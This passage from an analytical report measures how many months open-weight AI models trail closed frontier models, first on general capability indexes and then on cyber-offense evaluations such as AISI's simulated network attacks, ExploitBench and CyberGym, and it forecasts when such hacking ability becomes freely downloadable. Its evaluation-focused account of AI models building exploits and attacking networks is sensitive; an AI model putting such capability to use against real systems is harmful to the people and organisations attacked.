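The gap has varied widely around these averages. It disappeared for a while in 2024, when Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

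In this estimate, an open-weight model has caught up if the difference between its score and the closed model's is not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counts as catching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. In the September 2026 table, the first open-weight model to score above GPT-4 is Llama 3.1-405B, which was released 16 months after GPT-4.

Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 takes the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 day by day:

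1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest index among those already released.
2. Draw a random sample from all the benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and refit the whole index to it. Repeat this many times.
3. In each refit, compare the open-weight model with every model that has led the index. The open-weight model counts as caught up with a past leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.
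4. Find the most recent date on which the leader was a model it has caught up with. The lag for that day is the time since that date.
5. Average the daily lags.

The average is four months, and the average gap is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Step 3 compares two models within the same refit because their errors are correlated. In the May table, K2.6's 90% range runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's runs from 150.8 to 161.4. Treating the errors as independent would give a standard error of about 4.6 points for the difference. An open-weight model could then be 7.6 points behind and still count as caught up, and the lag would almost disappear.

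At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, the 8-point difference equals 6.9 months, which is longer than the four-month lag. The 5% rule accounts for much of this discrepancy. Epoch AI reports that the lag would be six months if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up to.

The strict version can be worked through by hand from the May table:

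| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI | First closed model above it | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 9.0 |
| 27 January–6 April | Kimi K2.5 | 148.22 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 6.8 |
| 7–19 April | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.2 |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.7 |

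The average lag, weighted by number of days, is 7.0 months. That is one month more than Epoch AI's figure of six, possibly because the published table comes from a slightly different fit. The same table reproduces the 8-point gap.

Epoch AI expects its estimate to be too short, if anything, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers hold some models back.

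### Why noisier tests shorten the lag

Under the 5% rule, a closed model counts as ahead only if it is clearly ahead. The less precise the index, the larger a lead has to be to count, so imprecision makes open-weight models seem to catch up sooner.

Suppose an open-weight model is exactly seven points behind a closed frontier that gains 14 points a year, a true lag of six months. The model beats a past leader in at least 5% of refits if the leader's advantage is less than 1.645 times the standard error of the difference. Each point of standard error therefore takes 1.4 months off the lag:

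| Standard error of the difference | Largest lead that counts as level | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 6.0 months |
| 1 point | 1.6 points | 4.6 months |
| 2 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 months |
| 3 points | 4.9 points | 1.8 months |
| 4 points | 6.6 points | 0.4 months |

The two months between Epoch AI's strict and lenient figures correspond to a standard error of about 1.4 points.

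A score near a benchmark's ceiling gives an imprecise estimate of capability. If the tests in an index saturate and nobody adds harder ones, the standard errors grow and the measured lag shrinks under this rule, even if the models' true positions stay the same. Poor testing of open-weight models has the same effect.

An analyst could also reverse the rule, so that an open-weight model counts as caught up only if it is clearly better than the closed one. Imprecise scores would then lengthen the measured lag. On a steady trend, the reversed rule would give a lag of about eight months, compared with four under Epoch AI's rule and six under the strict comparison. The analyst can report the strict figure as the estimate and the other two as its range.

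It also makes small changes over time hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes its May figure of four months as slightly larger than the October one, but four months is well inside October's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The October estimate is also an average over capability levels, while the May estimate is an average over days.

### Clocks on fixed thresholds

The threshold rule needs no fitted scale because it uses score levels on each benchmark. Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, and colleagues applied it in spring 2026 to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. On most of them they set a threshold every 5 percentage points. When the same pair of models determined the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, they counted the pair once, which left about 110 crossings.

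The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both sets it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the common trend is some evidence that the growth is real. The type of skill tested made little clear difference. Reasoning tests showed the longest lags, but all three were private.

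Averaging the clocks tends to give longer lags than the first-crossing rule, because a strong new model stops several clocks at once and some of them have been running for a long time. Kimi K3 raised the open frontier from 152.02 to 157.33 on the September index, passing five whole-number levels on one day:

| ECI level | First closed model to reach it | Clock when K3 came out |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 7.9 months |
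| 154 and 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 7.1 months |
| 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

Counting each pair of models once, the average clock is 6.2 months, while K3's first-crossing lag is 4.4 months. The average measures how long only closed models had reached those levels, and the first-crossing lag measures how long before K3 a closed model first reached K3's level. For example, Kimi K2.5 stopped a clock on ARC-AGI-2 that had run for about ten months, but this does not mean that K2.5 itself was ten months behind.

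The study has several weaknesses:

- Few benchmarks have results for every important model. If a model that nobody tested would probably have crossed a threshold first, the researchers dropped that threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to keep a threshold it had rejected.
- On only six of the 17 benchmarks did one independent tester run every model under comparable settings. On four others, the scores came largely from developers or outside submissions.
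- Testers of private benchmarks often run open-weight models through hosting companies, and a faulty installation there would lengthen the private lag.
- OpenAI has access to many FrontierMath problems, and closed developers may have seen some ARC-AGI tasks when testers sent them through their services. Any benefit would start the clocks too early and lengthen the private lag as well.

The last two problems suggest that 8 to 10 months is somewhat too long, while tuning for public benchmarks suggests that 4 to 6 months is too short. Ihle and colleagues speculate, without data to test it, that the lag on real work is longer than on either set, because closed developers have more business customers and more feedback from them.

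### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

Each lag has a start date and an end date, and an analyst who plots lags over time has to choose which one to use. Ihle and colleagues plot the 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 at January 2025, when R1 came out, which is the backward-looking choice. The forward-looking choice would be to plot it at September 2024, when o1-preview came out, but this causes problems for lags that have not yet ended.

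The September table shows why. These are the eight models that led the index from GPT-5 onward, with the time that each one's score went unmatched by an open-weight model, as of 1 September 2026:

| Closed model | Release | First open-weight model to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 243 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 182 days |
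| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 240 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 217 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 161 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None yet | More than 180 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None yet | More than 131 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None yet | More than 84 days |

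Open-weight models took 7.2 months on average to match the four closed models from 2025. Of the four from 2026, only GPT-5.3 Codex has been matched, after 5.3 months. Plotting these times by the closed model's release date would make the lag appear to have fallen by almost two months, but the 2026 figure includes only the quickest catch-up.

The unfinished waits are censored observations. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they use a survival curve, usually the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It tracks the share of cases still waiting after each length of time. When a wait ends, the analyst multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not end. An unfinished wait leaves the count when its data run out, without changing the share:

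| Days since release | Event | Cases in the count just before | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 and 131 | Data run out for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 8, then 7 | 100% |
| 161 | GPT-5.3 Codex matched | 6 | 83% |
| 180 | Data run out for GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 83% |
| 182 | GPT-5 Pro matched | 4 | 62% |
| 217 | GPT-5.2 Pro matched | 3 | 42% |
| 240 | Gemini 3 Pro matched | 2 | 21% |
| 243 | GPT-5 matched | 1 | 0% |

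The share falls below half at 217 days, so the median wait is 7.1 months. Treating all eight waits as finished would give an average of 5.9 months, which is too short.

Dropping the unfinished waits gives the same median here, because all three were still fairly short. The unfinished waits would matter more if open-weight progress stalled. If no open-weight model had matched those three closed models by 1 December, the median on the survival curve would have risen to 7.9 months, while the median of the finished waits would have stayed at 7.1.

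The eight cases also provide less evidence than eight independent ones would, because two open-weight releases, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3, ended all five finished waits. If Moonshot had released K3 two months later, three of the five would have been two months longer. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the unfinished waits will follow the same pattern as the finished ones, which might not hold if the newest closed models are harder to match.

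### The luck of first crossers

The first model to pass a threshold is often a lucky one, for the same reason that keeping only a model's best result overstates its ability. This winner's curse favors whichever group, open-weight or frontier, has more attempts.

For example, suppose testers run four equally good closed models on a 100-question test where each should score 50%. The standard error is 5 points, so the best of the four will score about 55% on average, while a single open-weight model of the same ability will average 50%. If the closed frontier gains 3 points a month on this test, the extra 5 points make it appear to reach a given score 1.7 months early. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so Ihle and colleagues expect this bias to lengthen the measured lag somewhat.

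The bias also affects a fitted index, because a frontier is a series of record scores. It is less severe because each index score averages many tests. For a single benchmark, the analyst can simulate the bias by resampling the questions, as in the check for rank reversals, and recording when each side first crosses the threshold in each resample.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The easiest way to get a lag is to apply the first-crossing rule to a published index, and many people use the one from Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, yaroslavvb did this for the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that had scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. The lag was longest for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and shortest for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, at 2.2 months.

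Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September table gives the opposite trend:

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Both columns use the same rule, so the difference comes from the indexes. For the two 2026 models, the ECI agrees better with CAISI's tests, which put V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six. The growth since early 2025 also agrees with the threshold study.

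The likely problem with DeepSeek-V3 is its age. yaroslavvb used one version of the index for every date, with tests hard enough for 2026 models. Older models therefore score near the bottom, where their order is noisy. yaroslavvb excluded one early model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above open-weight models that were clearly stronger at the time.

Cloutier and colleagues avoid that problem by using different benchmarks for each era. They set the best result in each era to 100, score every other model relative to it, and average the benchmarks with equal weight. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o about seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release, with scores of 94 to 96. Scores from different eras are not on the same scale, so the method can show when one model caught up with another within an era but can't compare the size of the gap across eras.

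Extending a trend line through such lags is riskier still. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* did this in June with the Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached a lag of zero on 3 December. But when Dborin averaged the lag over 18 separate benchmarks, it stayed flat at just under five months.

On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, or about three months. The lag of 64 days when the weights were released, about 2.1 months, is the figure to compare with yaroslavvb's. Even that comparison is loose, because Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder index in October.

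Both of Raschka's counts for K3.1 Pro start on 1 September 2026, when a closed model first reached its level. The 177-day count for Amazon's Ergo starts on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

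## Measuring the lag in cyber capability

Several groups estimated in 2026 how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skill, and their figures range from four months to about seven. They tested overlapping sets of models in different ways, so an analyst can trace much of the spread to choices each group made. On CyberGym, a nearly saturated benchmark, an open-weight model appeared in August to have overtaken the best closed models.

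### Short tasks and a long attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, published its estimate of the lag in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

The 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or cryptography. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need more than ten. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

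GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, which gives a lag of four months. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On 70 tasks, two models can score fairly far apart and still count as performing "about as well" as each other. If each solves three quarters of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 7 percentage points, so a difference of 14 points could be chance. AISI's best evidence that the matches are sound is a second run on its full suite of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, in which each open-weight model matched the same closed models as before.

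The long test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed.

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model for cyber even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on the network, which is outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

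AISI trusts the network result less, partly because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

Another tester's results favor the second explanation for GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found the model's technical depth on self-contained tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the other three did better on a suite of multi-stage attacks, where GLM-5.2 solved nothing. It often got through the early stages but then failed to build on that progress.

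AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 2026 lags on short tasks are clearly below that range, but GLM-5.2's lag on the network is within it, and V4 Pro's may be too. The evidence that the gap has narrowed therefore comes mostly from short tasks.

### Estimates from combined scales

CAISI fitted a separate item response model to cyber tasks alone, using ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two retired benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. It found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on this scale, which is the same four-month lag that AISI found on short tasks. The agreement gives the estimate some support because the two institutes used different tests.

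A scale built from so few benchmarks can come to depend on one of them. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, problems hosting the model limited them to a few tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases K3's overall cyber rating on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and therefore gives it a wider margin of error.

The joint assessment compares K3 with other models but does not estimate the lag in months. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

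Epoch AI's estimate comes from its Cyber ECI, a version of its capability index for hacking skill. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI has to add them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the procedure:

1. Add 34 cyber benchmarks to the general pool and refit the whole index by the older, non-Bayesian method.
2. Keep the difficulty and slope that this fit gives each benchmark.
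3. Estimate each model's capability again, using only its cyber scores.
4. Repeat the last step 2,000 times with resampled scores and slightly different difficulties and slopes, and report the range that covers the middle 90% of the results.

Epoch AI anchors its cyber index to the same two models as the general index, so it can't show whether hacking skill is rising faster than general capability, but it can still measure a lag. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model on the cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

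The index draws partly on AISI's work. Its first version, from June, counted each of AISI's four levels of short tasks as a separate benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It also used AISI's simulated networks.

Lyptus Research measured AI models' hacking skill by how long the tasks they can complete take humans, as METR does for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the study used 291 tasks and put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of about three hours.

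Lyptus also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which happens to match its estimate of the lag. If the lag follows that trend, open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models can. Testers who found shorter doubling times would convert the same difference into fewer months. AISI, for example, estimated the doubling time before Mythos Preview at between 4.1 and 5.0 months, depending on which model it left out of the fit.

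| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Scale from four benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open-weight models generally | 291 tasks timed by experts | 5.7 months |
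| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

AISI measured one model with one method and found a lag almost three months longer on the network than on short tasks. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show a similar effect within a single test, ExploitGym, in which a model tries to build a working attack from each of 869 known software flaws. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 and Claude Fable 5 solved 181. With six hours, they solved 130 and 247. The extra time helped the closed model more, so the gap grew from 76 tasks to 117.

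AISI and CAISI both used the closest-match rule, which ignores how far the frontier has moved since the matched model's release. The frontier had moved a long way by Epoch AI's estimates, which put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend in cyber capability since early 2025 and Mythos Preview about seven months ahead (90% range 3 to 13 months).

If Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were exactly on the trend in February, dividing the capability gap by the trend's pace would put GLM-5.2 about five and a half months behind GPT-5.5 and nine months behind Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's closest match, however, is four months old. AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

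The lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch on 14 August is mid-January to mid-February, around the release of Opus 4.6, but AISI and CAISI had already matched the weaker GLM-5.2 with that model. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's publication in October is mid-March to mid-April, around the release of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which fits the later dates better. If the count starts in October, the six to seven months would include about two months after launch, and the lag at launch would be four or five months.

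A measured lag applies only to the best open-weight model at the time, and the lead among open-weight models changed hands several times in 2026. It can also be unclear which version of a closed model was tested. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while others had used the much stronger version that selected companies received in April. An analyst who confused the two versions would misjudge how far the frontier had moved.

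A small test can also give a much shorter lag. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, from dualuse, reports that GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, on ten attack scenarios that a group of security researchers built from flaws they had found themselves. The questions were not public, which is a strength of the test, but with only ten scenarios, a couple of lucky results could reverse the order.

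**Elicitation.** Lyptus found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the doubling rate the study estimated. A tester who gave closed models the larger budget and open-weight models the smaller one could add more to the measured lag than any estimate in the table.

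Comparing models at equal token budgets doesn't account for the lower price of open-weight models' tokens. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An attacker could therefore give GLM-5.2 more than twice as many attempts for the same money. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results, and thinks its setup slightly underestimates these models.

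Time limits favor models that run quickly. Z.ai assumed a speed of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3 in its ExploitGym tests. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can generate at most about 830,000 tokens in two hours, and K3 at most about 290,000.

### Three scores within a point

At GLM-5.3's launch, Z.ai published cyber scores that suggested no lag at all on one benchmark. These are some of the results from its model page, *GLM-5.3*:

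| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, solved in six hours | 130 | 39 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

News reports differ on which Anthropic model scored 83.8%. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* calls it Mythos 5, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) calls it Fable 5. Z.ai's page labels it Fable 5 "w/ fallback", which probably refers to Anthropic passing some of Fable 5's requests to a weaker model as a safeguard. If that happened often on CyberGym, the score understates what Fable 5 can do.

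CyberGym contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, according to the benchmark's paper, *CyberGym*. A model gets the program's code and a description of a flaw that developers have already fixed, and must produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark therefore measures skill at reproducing known flaws, which is a different task from finding new ones.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to count as a win, because it solved only about 11 more tasks than Fable 5 and 14 more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the standard error of each gap is about 20 tasks (1.3 percentage points). Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 once, with no time limit, and its notes on CyberGym describe the settings for that model only. The technology company noze reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that on 18 August the model was not on the leaderboard kept by CyberGym's makers.

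The tie could mean that the models are equally good, that the benchmark is too easy to show a difference between them, or that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on similar tasks.

GLM-5.3 is worse than the closed models at building attacks, trailing by more than 20 points on ExploitBench and solving about half as many ExploitGym tasks. It could still be equally good at locating flaws, but the scores can't show whether it is, because, as Epoch AI pointed out in June, no unsaturated benchmark measures that skill.

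Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspected that the highest achievable score is below the remaining 95% or so. The instructions also do not make clear that a model must trigger the described flaw, not just any flaw. Anthropic reports that frontier models crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any flaw counts, so many of their remaining failures may come from finding a different flaw.

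The security company depthfirst reached a similar conclusion in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. It traced some failures to the testing software and to descriptions that contradict the official fix. It also reports that several companies claim scores above 90%, so a ceiling in the mid-80s would not be a hard limit. It suspects that differences between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark.

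GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains over GLM-5.2 come from later training. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and more than three times as high on ExploitGym, which means that much of what it learned was useful beyond CyberGym.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 can help separate the effect of CyberGym's ceiling from the effect of Z.ai's training, because Anthropic made both models. Opus 4.8 trails Fable 5 by 1.7 log-odds units on ExploitBench but by only 0.4 on CyberGym, and Z.ai's training can't explain that difference. It would be explained if CyberGym scores effectively top out at about 85%, or if they rise only slowly with capability.

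GLM-5.3 trails Fable 5 by 1.1 units on ExploitBench. If that gap shrank on CyberGym in the same proportion as Opus 4.8's did, or if CyberGym had a ceiling of 85%, GLM-5.3 would score 80% or 81%. With neither effect, it would score about 64%. It actually scored 84.5%, so either effect accounts for about 17 of the 21 points between 64% and the actual score. Practice on similar tasks, the unlimited time or a real strength at this kind of work could account for the other four.

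This calculation depends on a single control model and on scores from different testers. ExploitBench is also an imperfect reference. noze reports that only 36% to 83% of ExploitBench's recorded successes, depending on the model, used the flaw that the task intended.

### Tests that would explain the tie

GLM-5.3 failed about 234 of the 1,507 tasks and Fable 5 about 244. If their failures were unrelated, the two models would have only about 38 failed tasks in common. If faulty tasks set a ceiling, they would have most of their failed tasks in common. Hard but valid tasks would also produce shared failures, so someone would have to read the shared tasks to find out which are faulty.

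CyberGym has four settings that differ in how much the model is told. Most published scores come from Level 1, the second hardest, and testing at Level 0, the hardest, could restore much of the headroom. noze reports that GPT-4.1 scored 9.36% at Level 1 and 3.45% at Level 0, a drop of about one log-odds unit. The same drop would take a model from 84% to about 65%. If open-weight models trailed the frontier by more at Level 0 than at Level 1, that would suggest a ceiling at Level 1.

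Every flaw in CyberGym was public by 21 April 2025, so all these models may have seen the descriptions or the fixes in training. Testing the models on equally difficult flaws made public after their training would show whether memorization helped GLM-5.3 more than Fable 5.

Testing on new flaws would not show whether a model's training helps it only in CyberGym's format, but a benchmark with a different format could. One candidate is CyberGym-E2E, from the same research group, which has 920 tasks that require a model to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. If GLM-5.3 also tied with the closed models there, with all the scores well below the ceiling, equal ability would become the best explanation for the tie on CyberGym. If GLM-5.3 fell behind while Opus 4.8 kept its usual distance from Fable 5, practice on CyberGym-style tasks would be the more likely explanation.

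## Using a lag estimate in forecasts and release decisions

An analyst can add the lag to a closed model's release date to forecast the date by which anyone should be able to download a model with the same capability. AISI points out that defenders with access to the best closed models have until then to prepare.

A forecast must specify the capability, the event that starts the clock and the result that will count as arrival, so that it can be checked later. It also needs a forward-looking lag. Analysts usually publish backward-looking lags, which predict how long open-weight models will take to match today's frontier only if both open-weight and frontier models keep advancing at their past pace.

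### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. The company's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Lags of 4, 7 and 10 months cover the range that AISI measured for hacking skill in 2025 and 2026:

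| Lag | Forecast date | What open-weight models could do by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a newer Mythos model on simulated networks |
| 10 months | 7 February 2027 | Not yet known |

The four-month forecast was about three weeks too early for building attacks on known flaws. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and scheduled the release of its weights for 28 August, 4.7 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored within a few points of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and with only 41 tasks, that gap is too small to show which model is better.

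By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that open models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the same research as showing a near match. The scores fit either reading, so a forecaster who had not specified in advance what result would settle the forecast could claim success or failure.

Attacks on whole networks took longer. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with one Anthropic released in June. On a small simulated company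 network, K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

Mythos 5 is probably at least as strong as Mythos Preview. If so, open-weight models had reached Mythos Preview's level on networks by 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The lag would then be at most 6.9 months, counted from Anthropic's announcement, because another open-weight model may have reached that level sooner.

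The same arithmetic can forecast when open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September. Astra models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, while K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed in all 12 attempts. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027, and with a lag of ten months, it would arrive in July. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

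### Why such forecasts miss

Past lags can't predict jumps in capability, as AISI warned about its own July estimate. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the size of the jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April was uncertain because both models had saturated AISI's tests.

The pace of progress was also hard to estimate. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a closed model can handle tasks four times as long as the best open-weight model can, catching up takes two doublings, which is 16 months at the first rate and 9.4 months at the second.

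Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. A forecaster could have tried to allow for this jump by adding seven months to a lag of 4 to 7 months, which gives 11 to 14 months, or March to June 2027. The adjustment made this forecast worse, because Z.ai made a jump of its own and GLM-5.3 arrived long before then. One case can't show that the adjustment would usually make forecasts worse.

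**Models held back from release.** Three different events could start the clock for Mythos Preview, and they give three different waits for GLM-5.3's weights:

| Starting event | Date | Wait until 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview | 24 February | 6.1 months |
| Selected organizations get access | 7 April | 4.7 months |
| The related Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale | 9 June | 2.6 months |

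The middle row matters most for defenders, because they could begin repairs only once they had the model. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had kept the model secret until June, nobody outside the company could have made a forecast before then, and defenders would have had less than three months.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If the American companies test for longer, the lag measured from public release shrinks even though open-weight developers are no faster. Holding a model back could also slow open-weight developers, who can't train on its answers until they can use it. According to the same article, this kind of training, known as distillation, probably doesn't explain much of the Chinese companies'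 progress.

**Gains after release.** Further training of GLM-5.2's base model produced GLM-5.3 within two months. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training.

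Anyone with enough computing power can do this to weights that are already public, so a forecast that assumes progress must wait for the next big base model will tend to predict it too late. People also keep finding new uses for a finished model. Two months after GLM-5.3's release, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that the model could use Mozilla's published fixes to build attacks on Firefox users who had not yet received them, for about $1,000 in computing per attack. The launch benchmarks did not measure that skill.

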